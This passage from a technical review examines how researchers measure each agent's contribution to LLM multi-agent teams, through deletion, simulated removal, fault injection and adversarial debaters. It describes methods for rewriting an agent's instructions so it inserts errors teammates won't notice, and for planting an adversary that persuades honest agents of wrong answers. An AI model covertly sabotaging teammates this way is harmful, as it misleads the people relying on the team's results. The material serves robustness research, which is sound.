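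The figures are compatible because the 3.5 points come from deleting one agent from a full team, while a Shapley value also includes deletions from small teams, where almost any agent is useful. Suppose the two agents in the earlier example interfere with each other, so that together they solve 56% of the tasks instead of 60%. Deleting one now raises the score by 0.04. But each agent's Shapley value is −0.28, the average of +0.04 for being deleted first and −0.60 for being deleted second. An engineer would be right to delete one of the two agents even though both have strongly negative values.

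The 80 values cover every agent, while the 3.5-point gain comes from deleting only the agent in each team that looked most dispensable. The experimenters ranked the agents on 100 tasks and measured the effect of deletion on the other 200, so the gain isn't exaggerated by choosing agents that were merely unlucky in the ranking.

The 3.5-point gain is still modest, at seven tasks out of 200, and uneven. The peer team gained 8 points, so the other three topologies gained only about 2 on average. The peer team has no orchestrator to stop its two agents with the same role from both doing the same job. A duplicate email or customer record would leave the databases in the wrong state, which may be why this team benefited most from losing a member.

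Across the four benchmarks, deleting the most dispensable agent raised or preserved success in 12 of the 16 teams. On BrowseComp-Plus, it lowered success by 1 to 4 points in the three topologies where agents communicate. The gains were larger when Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with cheaper models on three benchmarks. Success rose in 83% of those teams, and the average change was 6.4 points.

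### Asking agents to disregard a colleague

Deleting an agent requires running the team again without it. *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method called IntrospecLOO that takes less computation. After the full team debates a question as usual, the experimenter names one agent and asks each of the others to reconsider the question while disregarding that agent's answers. A majority vote on their new answers serves as an estimate of the result of a debate without that agent.

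This needs one extra round instead of a new debate. With N agents and T rounds, token use grows with N rather than with T × N², because agents in a new debate would have to read each other's answers in every round.

Cui and colleagues compared the method with actually removing an agent in debates about school mathematics, multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and biographies of computer scientists. Most of the agents ran on GPT-3.5, and one or more of the others ran on a weaker model. The researchers concluded that the simulated results closely match those from real removal.

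Their own results are less encouraging. In one experiment, they removed a strong agent from teams of three, four and five on each of the three tasks, nine cases in all. On average, real removal changed accuracy by 5.1 points, and the simulated result differed from the real one by 3.9 points. Real and simulated removal moved accuracy in the same direction in only six of the nine cases. For the team of three on the biographies, real removal lowered accuracy from 59.5% to 46.8%, while simulated removal lowered it only to 55.9%.

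Cui and colleagues also argue that the methods are consistent because the differences between them lie within "limits of agreement". But these limits are calculated from the differences themselves, as their average plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, so nearly all the differences would fall inside them even if the two methods disagreed badly.

Lu and colleagues tested a variant of simulated removal on a much larger scale. They gave the full team's transcripts to a separate language model, the judge, instead of asking the debating agents to reconsider. They told the judge which agents to disregard and asked whether the others would still have succeeded. They compared its predictions with real runs for every possible combination of agents.

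On PlanCraft, the judge was wrong in 30% to 52% of individual cases, mostly because it predicted success for teams that failed. GPT-5.4, a more capable judge, overestimated the reduced teams more than GPT-5-mini did. Asking the judge to follow a detailed rubric, revise its answer or take a majority vote did not reliably improve its predictions.

The judges were better at ranking the teams than at predicting their scores. On PlanCraft with an orchestrator and no links between workers, the rank correlation between predicted scores and those from real deletion was 0.67 to 0.80, depending on the judge. Two sets of real runs correlated with each other at 0.76 to 0.86, so some judges came close to the best achievable result. But their predicted scores were so far off that always guessing the average would have been more accurate. When the workers could also message each other, the rank correlation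 was between −0.08 and 0.14.

Even a roughly correct ordering of the agents can lead to bad decisions. When the experimenters used the judge's scores to choose one agent to delete, success fell in 11 of the 16 teams, compared with four when they used results from real deletion. But evaluating all the combinations on PlanCraft cost about $27 with the judge, compared with $705 with real runs.

One likely reason for the failure is that the other agents' messages already contain what they learned from the missing one. If the Coder read the Planner's plan, a judge that disregards the Planner's messages still sees a program based on that plan. The LiveCodeBench results fit this explanation. The judges correctly gave teams without a Coder almost no chance of success when agents worked alone, but rated such teams substantially higher when agents communicated, even though these teams still could not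 solve anything.

Language models are also bad at disregarding what they have read. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which judges that see earlier scores move their own scores towards them, even when told to disregard them.

Models also can't reliably identify what influenced their output. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, deleted single words from a model's reasoning to find those whose deletion changed the model's most likely next word. They then asked the same model whether deleting each of these words would make a difference. Depending on the model and dataset, Qwen models wrongly answered no for 31.3% to 79.7% of the words, and Gemma models for 10.7% to 46.4%. An agent that misjudges the effect of a single word is also unlikely to judge correctly how another agent affected its whole answer.

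*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way around this for single models. The model can put the question to a fresh copy of itself that never received a given piece of information, rather than imagine what it would have decided without it. In a debate, one could delete the colleague's messages from the transcript and give the rest to a fresh copy of each agent. But this would work fully only in the first exchange, because later messages from the other agents would still reflect what the colleague had told them.

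Even if an agent could disregard a colleague perfectly, the result would not match a real removal. In a real run without the Planner, the Coder might ask for clarification or write its own plan, and the Tester would then respond to a different program. Simulated removal misses these changes because it starts from a conversation in which the Planner took part.

### Accuracy and ethics in a medical team

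An agent's importance also depends on what the score measures. Lu and colleagues examined MDTeamGPT, a team of agents that simulates a medical consultation. A triage doctor assigns the case to specialists, who discuss it over several rounds while a lead physician summarises. A safety reviewer checks the conclusion, and another reviewer extracts the doctors' reasoning and stores it for later cases.

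All the agents originally ran on GPT-5-mini. The experimenters replaced it with Qwen 3.5 in one role at a time, then tested the team on 100 questions about diagnosis and treatment and 200 about medical ethics. Ranking the roles by their effect on accuracy gave nearly the reverse order of ranking them by their effect on the ethics score. Replacing the specialists' model slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, more than any other replacement. The safety reviewer was an exception to this trade-off, since replacing its model lowered both accuracy (by 0.01) and the ethics score (by 0.08).

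Replacing the model behind the specialists, the triage doctor and the reasoning reviewer all at once raised the ethics score by 4 points and left accuracy unchanged. Deleting three agents instead lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points and reduced accuracy slightly. The system apparently needed agents in these roles, but it scored higher on ethics when a different model filled them.

The near reversal is less certain than it looks. With 100 questions, a 0.01 change in accuracy is one question, so a few lucky or unlucky answers could reorder the accuracy ranking. The changes in the ethics score are larger: 12 questions for the specialists and 16 for the safety reviewer. If the experimenters tested the final team on the same questions they had used to choose the three roles, some of the 4-point gain would come from picking roles that happened to do well on those questions.

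### Replacing a model when agents do not communicate in text

Replacing an agent is simple in all these teams because the agents write to each other in ordinary language, which any language model can read. Some newer systems use latent communication, in which one agent sends another its internal representations instead of text. These can be hidden states, the long lists of numbers that represent each word fragment as a model processes its input. Sending them saves the time needed to write a message and read it again.

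Different models use different representations. These may differ in length, and a pattern that carries information in one model may be meaningless in another. Developers therefore train an interface, a small component that converts the sender's representations into input the receiver can use. It works for the pair of models they trained it on.

*LatBridge* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to an existing system of this kind when the sender's model changes but the interface stays the same. The receiver got a fixed instruction and the sender's signal but not the task itself, so it depended entirely on the signal. The models were small, with about half a billion and one billion parameters. The tasks were competition mathematics and choosing the next action in a simulated household.

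| Task | Receiver | Original sender | No signal | New sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen | 12.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Mathematics | Llama | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Household | Qwen | 23.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Household | Llama | 19.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On mathematics, the new sender preserved between 1.5% and 10% of the benefit of communication, and even 10% is only about one question in 200. On the household task, it preserved none. The receiver could not read the new sender's signal, however well the new model understood the task, so the scores alone don't show that the original sender's model was vital or that the new one was useless. Replacing an agent in such a system amounts to deleting it unless the experimenter also replaces the interface.

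Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by placing a third model, the Bridge, between the two agents. One interface connects the sender to the Bridge and another connects the Bridge to the receiver, so a developer who changes the sender has to train only the first interface. With matching interfaces, the small models averaged 14.8% on mathematics and 27.3% on the household task over eight combinations of sender, Bridge and receiver. The experiments cover only a single link between two agents, so they do not show how errors would build up in a larger team.

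LatBridge also allows replacement experiments, but replacing the model also changes its interface. A drop in the score could mean that the new model is worse or that its interface is badly trained. One could estimate the interface's effect by training a new interface for the original model and checking how much the score changes.

A replacement test can also find no effect for a trivial reason. A faster version of LatBridge builds the receiver's input from the task text and ignores the sender's hidden states, so its scores are identical for both senders. With a Qwen Bridge and a Qwen receiver, for instance, accuracy on mathematics is 16.5% whichever model is the sender. This version is also more accurate on average than the one that uses the sender's signal, with 18.0% against 14.8% on mathematics for the small models and 50.5% against 28.7% for larger ones.

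## Making one agent produce errors

Teammates can see when an agent has been deleted, but a faulty agent keeps sending messages that look like ordinary work, so the others have to find its errors before they can correct them. Bad risk assessments probably misled the medical team in Jiang, Zhu and Zhu's experiment in this way.

### Rewriting an agent's instructions or its messages

An experimenter can rewrite an agent's instructions so that it makes mistakes, or alter its messages before the other agents read them. Huang, Zhou and colleagues automated both methods in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025).

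AutoTransform, a tool by Huang and colleagues, uses a language model to rewrite an agent's instructions. The model reads the agent's role description, lists ways an agent with that job could make errors without its teammates noticing, and writes a new description that keeps the job but adds the errors. The experimenter has little control over when the agent errs or how badly. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 agents to put errors in 20% of their lines of code, the actual share averaged 1.6%. When they asked for 40%, it averaged 9.5% and ranged from 0 to 90%.

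AutoInject intercepts the agent's messages and uses a language model to replace some of their lines or sentences with wrong ones. The message error rate, P_m, is the probability that it corrupts a message. The within-message error rate, P_e, is the share of lines or sentences it replaces in a corrupted message. With P_m = 0.5 and P_e = 0.2, it corrupts half of the messages and replaces a fifth of the lines or sentences in those, so about P_m × P_e = 10% of what the agent sends is wrong. The defaults are P_m = 1 and P_e = 0.2.

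The methods also differ in how the agent responds when a teammate objects to an error. Under AutoTransform, the agent has rewritten instructions and may defend the error or abandon it. Under AutoInject, the agent still has its original instructions and will normally correct the error, although at P_m = 1 the software corrupts the correction too. In the causal notation introduced earlier, AutoTransform replaces one agent's factor, while AutoInject keeps every agent's factor and adds a step between one agent and the agents that read its messages.

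Neither method reproduces ordinary mistakes exactly. *MASIF* (2026) examines errors that arise naturally in teams. The agent that made the error corrected it in the same turn or the next in 20.3% of cases, an orchestrator intervened in 9.8%, and another worker repaired the damage in 1.4%. AutoInject acts after the agent has finished writing, so it bypasses some of this self-correction and may exaggerate the harm that ordinary mistakes do. It is better suited to purposes like that of *Aegis* (2025), which uses a similar pair of methods to turn successful runs into failed ones where the agent at fault is known.

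### Six teams with one faulty agent

Huang and colleagues' main results are now mostly of historical interest because their agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They sorted six existing systems into three types of structure. Linear systems are pipelines, and in flat systems all agents write to each other. Hierarchical systems combine the two, with a higher-level agent above others that exchange messages.

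| Structure | System | Agents | Faulty agent | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MetaGPT | 5 | Code engineer | All four |
| Linear | Self-collaboration | 3 | Coder | Programming only |
| Flat | Camel | 2 | Assistant | All four |
| Flat | SPP | 2 to 5 | Programmer | Programming only |
| Hierarchical | MAD | 3 | One of two debaters | All four |
| Hierarchical | AgentVerse | 4 | Solver | All four |

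The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 ambiguous sentences to translate, and 80 pairs of chatbot answers to compare. The experimenters corrupted one agent at a time and did not tell the others.

Averaged over both models and both methods, hierarchical systems lost 5.5 points out of 100, flat systems 10.5 and linear systems 23.7. These are differences in score, although the paper's abstract gives them as percentages. Relative to the intact teams' scores, the losses are about 9%, 17% and 39%.

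Performance fell most on programming, by an average of 22.6 points, followed by arithmetic (9.9), comparing answers (5.4) and translation (4.7). One wrong line can make a program fail its tests, but an error in one sentence of a translation only lowers its quality.

The more harmful method depended on the model. With GPT-3.5, rewriting the agent's instructions (AutoTransform) lowered performance by 11.4 points, and altering its messages lowered it by 12.1. With GPT-4o, the losses were 18.2 and 11.3 points. Huang and colleagues explain that GPT-3.5 agents gradually lost track of the instruction to make errors once teammates asked for corrections, while GPT-4o agents followed it more reliably. The same rewritten instructions therefore produce more errors in a better model, which makes AutoTransform a poor way to compare how robust different models are.

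AutoInject allows a fairer comparison of error doses. On the programming problems, the six GPT-3.5 teams averaged 64.7% when intact and 60.6% with both error rates at 0.2. Raising P_m, which makes errors more frequent, to 0.6 lowered the average to 47.5%. Raising P_e, which makes them denser, to 0.6 lowered it only to 53.8%, although about 12% of the lines are wrong in both cases. Huang and colleagues conclude that frequent errors do more harm than dense ones. But raising P_m or P_e to 0.4 instead gave almost identical averages, 52.9% and 53.1% respectively. Results also varied by system. Self-collaboration scored 65.9% with more frequent errors and only 39.0% with denser ones.

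Very dense errors can be easier to catch. Three of the six systems did slightly better with P_e at 0.6 than at 0.4, apparently because the other agents noticed something was wrong and asked for a correction.

Syntactic errors, which break the rules of the programming language, lowered the average to 47.8%, while semantic errors, which leave a program that runs but does the wrong thing, lowered it to 39.2%. Self-collaboration uses an external compiler to check its code, and syntactic errors lowered its score only from 76.2% to 75.6%, while semantic errors lowered it to 40.9%. AgentVerse and SPP, however, lost more to syntactic errors than to semantic ones.

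### Errors that raised the score

Some teams did better with a faulty agent. With syntactic errors injected, for example, MAD solved eight more programming problems, and its score rose from 62.2% to 67.1%.

Huang and colleagues report their largest gain, 12.1%, for MAD with GPT-3.5 on comparing chatbot answers. This is probably a relative increase, because each comparison is worth 1.25 points and 12.1 is not a multiple of 1.25. It fits a rise from 33 correct answers to 37, which could easily be luck.

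Chance is a less convincing explanation for the overall pattern. Across all combinations of system, task and model, altering messages raised the score in 10 of 36 cases, while rewriting instructions raised it in only one of 36. But eight of those ten gains were in translation and comparing answers, where the average loss was small enough that a little noise could turn it into a gain.

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is double checking, in which an obvious error leads another agent to ask for a correction, and the resulting rewrite also fixes earlier errors. In one Camel conversation, a Fibonacci program already contained a mistake when AutoInject added a second one just below it. The other agent pointed out only the injected mistake, but the rewrite fixed both.

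The other explanation is that an injected error can break a deadlock. MAD's debaters run on the same model and sometimes repeat themselves, and a large error may turn the discussion in a new direction.

Double checking would also explain why altered messages helped more often than rewritten instructions. Under AutoInject, the agent that receives the complaint works normally and can repair everything, while under AutoTransform it has instructions to keep making errors. But a repair is only useful if AutoInject doesn't then alter it, so there should be more gains at low message error rates. The evidence for this is weak. With both rates at 0.2, only MetaGPT solved more programming problems than when intact, and it solved only four more.

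To test whether the error itself helps, an experimenter could run a control in which the agent's work is sent back for another look without an injected error. If scores rose as much as they did with the error, the gain would come from the extra round of revision, which an engineer could add without a faulty agent.

### Faulty task-givers

In the main experiments, the faulty agent did the work itself. Huang and colleagues also corrupted agents that assign work to others. On the programming problems, Camel scored 25.3% when its task-giver was faulty and 29.3% when its worker was. MetaGPT scored 22.0% with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty engineer.

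The proposed explanation is that a worker's role is to carry out instructions, so it rarely questions a bad one. In Camel, the worker struggled to recognise harmful instructions from the task-giver. A task-giver that receives a bad program, however, can send it back. A wrong specification can also mislead any tester that relies on it, because a program that matches the specification will seem correct.

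The explanation is plausible, but the gaps are only about seven or eight problems out of 164. The comparison may also mix the two methods, because Huang and colleagues describe it as a test of AutoTransform, but the workers' scores match those they report for AutoInject on the same agents.

A test with two faulty agents provides better evidence. AgentVerse answered 28% of the arithmetic questions correctly when intact and 16% when the solver had rewritten instructions. Rewriting the instructions of both the solver and the critic lowered this to 14%, while rewriting those of the solver and the planner lowered it to 2%. However, when messages were altered instead of instructions, the results were 14% with the critic and 12% with the planner, a difference of one question.

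### A challenge instruction and an inspector

Huang and colleagues tried two protections. The Challenger is an addition to each agent's role description that allows the agent to question the messages it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message, checks it and corrects it. They tested both on the two weaker structures, using Self-collaboration and Camel. Self-collaboration's programming scores were:

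| | No protection | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Rewritten instructions | 43.3% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Altered messages | 40.9% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 73.8% |

With both protections, the team recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 points it had lost to rewritten instructions, or 96.4%.

Adding the Challenger recovered 27 points, more than the 18-point gap between linear and hierarchical systems in the main results, without giving the agents new information or a better model. All the agents run on the same model, so the tester could probably have found many of the coder's errors from the start, but its role did not include this. Much of this linear system's weakness therefore came from how its designers wrote the roles.

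The Inspector requires an extra model call for every message, and it works only if the Inspector itself is sound.

### Whether two systems can represent a structure

The claim that hierarchies are more resilient is based on very few systems. Self-collaboration and SPP only write programs, so on the other three tasks MetaGPT is the only linear system and Camel is the only flat one. Even with two systems in each group, chance is hard to rule out, because both hierarchical systems would beat both linear ones one time in six if structure had no effect.

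Nor did both hierarchical systems clearly do better. With GPT-3.5 and semantic errors, the programming scores changed as follows:

| System | Structure | Intact | Semantic errors | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | 50.0% | 26.8% | 23.2 |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 76.2% | 40.9% | 35.3 |
| Camel | Flat | 62.2% | 29.3% | 32.9 |
| SPP | Flat | 65.2% | 34.8% | 30.4 |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 62.2% | 53.7% | 8.5 |
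| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 72.6% | 49.4% | 23.2 |

AgentVerse and MetaGPT lost the same number of points, but AgentVerse kept a larger share of its score. When the errors were syntactic, Self-collaboration, a linear system, lost 0.6 points, and AgentVerse, a hierarchical one, lost 29.3.

An obvious explanation for MAD's small loss is that only one of its two debaters is faulty. Both work on the same question, so the judge always sees an answer from a sound agent as well, whereas self-collaboration has only one coder. Huang and colleagues attribute the resilience of hierarchies to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of an answer, but having several versions has little to do with hierarchy, since one could add a second coder to a pipeline without adding a manager.

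Their additional experiments give some support to the ranking. With Llama-3.1-70B, hierarchical systems lost the least under both methods, 9.2 points with rewritten instructions and 20.5 with altered messages. Linear systems lost 61.9 and 35.1 points, and flat ones 37.8 and 40.2, so which of these two lost more depends on the method. Huang and colleagues also built two new teams of four agents, one with a leader and one in which every agent talks to every other. On arithmetic, the team with a leader lost 6 and 8 points and the team without one lost 8 and 12, but the differences between the teams are only one and two questions.

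A better test would change the structure and hold everything else fixed. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes such a design for diagnosing failures. It has four topologies in one codebase, which differ only in their links and pattern of repetition, with 102 runs of each.

### Fifteen faults in three systems

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a wider range of faults and newer models. It introduced 15 types of fault by changing prompts, rewriting what agents produce or remember, or redirecting messages.

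| Method | Fault | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Role ambiguity | An agent's role includes a conflicting second role |
| | Blind trust | An agent has orders to accept another's output unchecked |
| | Instruction conflict | The user's request contains incompatible demands |
| | Instruction ambiguity | The request uses vague terms instead of precise ones |
| Rewriting | Inexecutable plan | The plan contains circular steps or tools that don't exist |
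| | Critical information loss | The plan lacks an essential constraint |
| | Memory loss | Part of the conversation history is missing |
| | Context length violation | Excessive compression leaves the agent an incomplete history |
| | Hallucination | False statements replace facts |
| | Tool selection error | The agent's request names the wrong tool |
| | Parameter filling error | The request has wrong values in the right format |
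| | Parameter format error | The request has a broken format |
| Routing | Message cycle | Messages return to their sender |
| | Message storm | The receiver gets many copies of one message |
| | Broadcast amplification | Messages go to agents that don't need them |

Only some of these faults make one specific agent faulty. A conflict or ambiguity in the user's request reaches every agent that reads it, and the routing faults leave each agent's own work intact.

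An error in shared input may be harder to repair than the same error given to one agent, because no agent has a clean copy to check it against. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests six workflows with Qwen models, giving the error to every agent that reads the shared input in some runs and to only one agent in others.

Jia and colleagues tested three systems of different kinds, each on a different task. MetaGPT, a pipeline, wrote programs. Table-Critic, which has a judge that sends bad answers back for revision, answered questions about tables. Camel, a pair of agents, shopped on a simulated website.

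| System | Tasks | GPT-5, no fault | DeepSeek-V3, no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 164 | 99.0% | 89.0% |
| Table-Critic | 400 | 87.0% | 78.3% |
| Camel | 251 | 37.8% | 33.0% |

They measured the overall effect of each fault with a robustness score:

robustness score = tasks solved with the fault / tasks solved without it

The numerator is meant to count only tasks that the intact team had solved. Dividing by the intact team's successes makes systems with different abilities easier to compare, but a score below 100% does not by itself show that the fault did harm. If a team has an 80% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and it reruns the tasks it solved without any fault, it will solve only about 80% of them again. Jia and colleagues ran each task once, so their scores combine the effect of the fault with this ordinary variation. A second run without a fault would have measured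 the variation.

Some of the effects are too large for this to matter. With vague or contradictory requests, MetaGPT kept at most 13.7% of its successes and Table-Critic kept 16.7% to 40.5%. These drops may be weak evidence about the teams, though. If the user's request no longer states how to sort the data, for example, even a perfect team can only guess what the hidden tests expect.

Faults in the plan are more informative. When the plan could not be executed, MetaGPT kept 55.9% of its successes with GPT-5 and 43.8% with DeepSeek-V3, while Table-Critic kept over 89% with either model. Jia and colleagues attribute Table-Critic's robustness to its loop of criticism and revision. When the plan left out information, MetaGPT kept over 90% of its successes and Camel kept about 67%. They attribute MetaGPT's result to its shared message pool, where later agents could look up the missing information.

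These explanations fit how the systems work, but they rest on one system per structure, each tested on a different task. A bad plan may simply matter more in programming than in answering questions about a table. Switching off Table-Critic's revision loop and repeating the test would show how much the loop contributes.

The routing faults had little effect on MetaGPT, which kept over 93% of its successes because its software removes duplicates and sends agents only relevant messages. Jia and colleagues could not test these faults on the other two systems, which have no comparable communication module.

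### Whether the team notices, fixes and recovers

A robustness score does not show how a team coped with a fault. Jia and colleagues therefore analysed the logs and calculated three more rates:

noticed = tasks in which the team responded to the fault / tasks with the fault

fixed = tasks in which the response corrected the fault / tasks in which the team responded

saved = tasks that ended in success / tasks in which the team responded

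Suppose a team responds to the fault in 60 of 100 tasks, a rate of 60%. Of those 60 tasks, it corrects the fault in 45 and completes 40, so the fixed rate is 75% and the saved rate is 67%. A saved rate below the fixed rate suggests that some tasks failed even after the team corrected the immediate error. The saved rate can also be higher, since a team sometimes completes a task without correcting the fault.

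The measures work well for wrong or malformed tool requests, which usually produce an error message. Built-in mechanisms such as automatic retries responded in at least 85% of tasks and corrected the fault whenever they responded. The saved rates were lower, but all were above 61%.

The noticed rate is much less useful for faults that produce no error message, because it does not show how often an agent recognised that something was wrong. It is 100% by construction for role ambiguity and blind trust, since Jia and colleagues count the changed prompt itself as triggering a response. It is also 100% for what they call reasoning-level hallucinations, even though the possible behaviours they list include an agent fully accepting the false information and acting on it.

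GPT-5 classified the behaviours in the logs, and its labels agreed closely with human ones on a validation set (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.94). But automated labels can be systematically wrong. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examines an experiment in which agents planned a trip and some of them had errors inserted in their instructions. The model that scored their messages counted an agent's report of a teammate's error as the agent's own error, which penalised the behaviour that a study of fault tolerance is meant to detect.

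### A judge with orders not to check

Jia and colleagues tested a blind trust fault in Table-Critic, where a generator writes an answer with its reasoning and a judge decides whether the answer needs revision. They told the judge to trust the generator unconditionally, then planted errors in the generator's reasoning.

The team kept 22 of its 348 successes (6.32%) with GPT-5 and 221 of 313 (70.61%) with DeepSeek-V3. It kept about ten times as many successes with DeepSeek-V3, the weaker model.

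The judge could start a revision only by disobeying its instructions. In nearly all of its failures, GPT-5 followed them and accepted the faulty reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 often questioned the reasoning anyway, so its poorer instruction-following protected the team. Similarly, under AutoTransform, GPT-4o was the better model and carried out a harmful instruction more faithfully.

This doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse at finding errors. In MetaGPT, where recovery did not require disobedience, GPT-5 kept 45.3% of its successes when the experimenters planted false statements, compared with 23.3% for DeepSeek-V3. Engineers will usually want a judge to obey legitimate orders, but they should not tell it to accept everything if they want it to find errors.

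Blind trust also corrupts two agents at once, so the loss is not a leave-one-out score for either. Separating their effects would require four versions of the team: intact, with errors in the generator only, with the trusting instruction in the judge only, and with both. Comparing the team with only the generator's errors to the team with both faults would show how much damage the judge's instruction adds. Table-Critic's robustness to bad plans suggests that a judge free to object would have caught many of the generator's errors, but bad plans are a different kind of error.

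Under blind trust, MetaGPT and Camel failed every task they had previously solved. The experimenters both planted errors and disabled the check, so this result does not show that blind trust alone would make the systems fail.

### Tests with newer models

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built AgentChaos, a tool that interferes with the replies agents receive from their language models. It can return an error, delay a reply, empty it, cut it short, garble it or put it in the wrong format. Varying the timing and combining faults gives 65 settings. The table shows the average points four teams lost on the same 164 programming problems that Huang and colleagues used.

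| Team | GPT-5.2 | Seed-1.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder (pipeline) | 49.3 | 46.8 | 48.6 | 46.5 |
| MAD (debate) | 18.3 | 19.1 | 24.2 | 17.7 |
| AutoGen (conversation) | 21.4 | 20.0 | 19.4 | 15.4 |
| EvoMAC (repeated revision) | 23.5 | 20.6 | 18.5 | 19.9 |

Only the pipeline's last place is the same for all four models, although the project's website describes the ranking as identical. EvoMAC loses the least with Claude but the second most with the other three models.

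The pipeline's large losses agree with what Huang and colleagues found for linear systems. The choice of model also makes little difference, at most 6.5 points for any system. But the experiment again includes only one pipeline, which may be fragile for reasons unrelated to its shape, such as how its software handles an empty reply. The faults also affect model calls from any agent, so the experiment does not measure the damage from errors in one chosen agent.

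Faults that look like normal output can do more harm than an obvious crash, because software usually retries after a crash. In the AgentChaos experiments, cutting replies short was the most harmful basic fault, and existing diagnostic methods identified it correctly only 4.3% of the time.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, came closer to a controlled test of structure. They built three workflows in the same software and ran them on 100 tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. They dropped, delayed, shortened or altered messages between agents, matched each faulty run with a clean one, and repeated every condition three times.

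Their flat workflow succeeded in 53.0% of the faulty runs, the sequential one in 3.3%, and the hierarchical one in 3.2%. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, by contrast, the hierarchical structure was the most resilient.

The flat workflow has an advantage, which the labels don't explain, because its worker sends evidence both to a verifier and directly to the agent that makes the final decision. When the message to the verifier was lost, the flat workflow's success rate was 66.5 points higher than the sequential one's. When the fault occurred before the worker had produced its evidence, the difference was less than a point. In a smaller test, the flat workflow failed all 18 runs when the fault reached every copy of the evidence.

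The other two workflows scored very low partly because the scoring rule can require the expected evidence to arrive as well as a correct answer. One run with a correct answer counted as a failure because three evidence fields were missing. Even so, changing the model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs, while changing to the flat workflow rescued 19.3% to 27.0%.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, also found that a central agent gave little protection. They planted one false statement in a team and tracked how many agents came to rely on it. By the end, all the agents in the centralised team relied on it, as did 98% in the decentralised team and 92% in the layered one. These figures measure how far the error spread, and an error that spreads further does not necessarily lower the score more.

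A second path helps against only some kinds of error. Zhou and colleagues corrupted a message on one link, so the copy on the other link stayed intact. If the worker itself had made the error, it would have sent it along both links, and the final agent would have needed an independent source to detect it.

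## One adversarial or mistaken agent in a debate

In a debate, each agent answers the question before reading the others' answers, so it has an independent answer to check theirs against. An adversary therefore has to persuade the other agents to change answers they have already reached.

### How a debate works

Most of the experiments below use a form of debate that Yilun Du and colleagues introduced in 2023. Several agents, usually three, answer the same question separately. Then, for a fixed number of rounds, they read each other's answers and reasoning and update their own. The group's answer is the one most agents give at the end. In some versions, an additional agent, called a judge, reads the debate and chooses the answer instead.

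Debates suit intervention experiments because every agent answers the whole question in every round. An experimenter can record whether each agent was right, whether it changed its answer, and whether it moved towards a particular teammate's answer. The first answers are especially useful because no agent has influenced another yet. In a pipeline, it is harder to tell whether one agent has adopted another's view, because each produces something different.

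### An adversary among three agents

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024), Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues put one adversary into debates among three agents that ran on the same model. They gave the adversary a wrong answer, told it to persuade the others, and reminded it in each round to keep its answer. The other two agents tried to answer correctly. Each debate had three rounds, including the first, in which the agents answered separately.

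The questions covered general knowledge and reasoning (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medical entrance exams (MedMCQA) and US Supreme Court cases (Scalr). The experimenters ran 100 questions from each set five times.

They compared the accuracy of the majority vote in the first and last rounds. They also compared agreement with the adversary, which is the average share of the other agents that give the adversary's answer. A persuasive adversary should lower accuracy and raise agreement. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the change in agreement in brackets.

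| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA | Scalr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.6 (−10.4) | −6.0 (−10.0) | −5.6 (−4.7) | +8.8 (−5.9) |
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 (+40.1) | −29.6 (+27.5) | −20.0 (+39.8) | −22.2 (+35.0) |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 (+32.9) | −25.4 (+39.1) | −23.2 (+42.9) | −14.4 (+41.9) |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 (+17.7) | −23.2 (+20.0) | −11.8 (+26.5) | −9.4 (+29.9) |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 (+19.4) | −8.6 (+9.8) | −9.0 (+23.4) | −10.6 (+23.3) |

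With the four weaker models, the adversary succeeded on every dataset. On the medical questions, the honest Llama agents' accuracy fell from 43.1% to 15.9%, which is worse than guessing among four options.

GPT-4o did much better, but the same model played both sides, so we can't tell from the experiment whether GPT-4o is hard to persuade or is a poor adversary. Some evidence suggests it was a poor adversary. On MMLU, the adversary gave the right answer to 33% of the questions in the first round, despite its instructions, and to 16% in the last. The honest agents' accuracy fell by only 1.5 points over the same rounds, so most of the 6-point drop in the group's accuracy probably came from the adversary's own votes, which were wrong more often by the end.

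Longer debates did not help. Amayuelas and colleagues ran up to nine rounds on TruthfulQA, and honest agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. The researchers also tested groups of two to six agents. Larger groups were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell about as much as that of smaller groups from the first round to the last.

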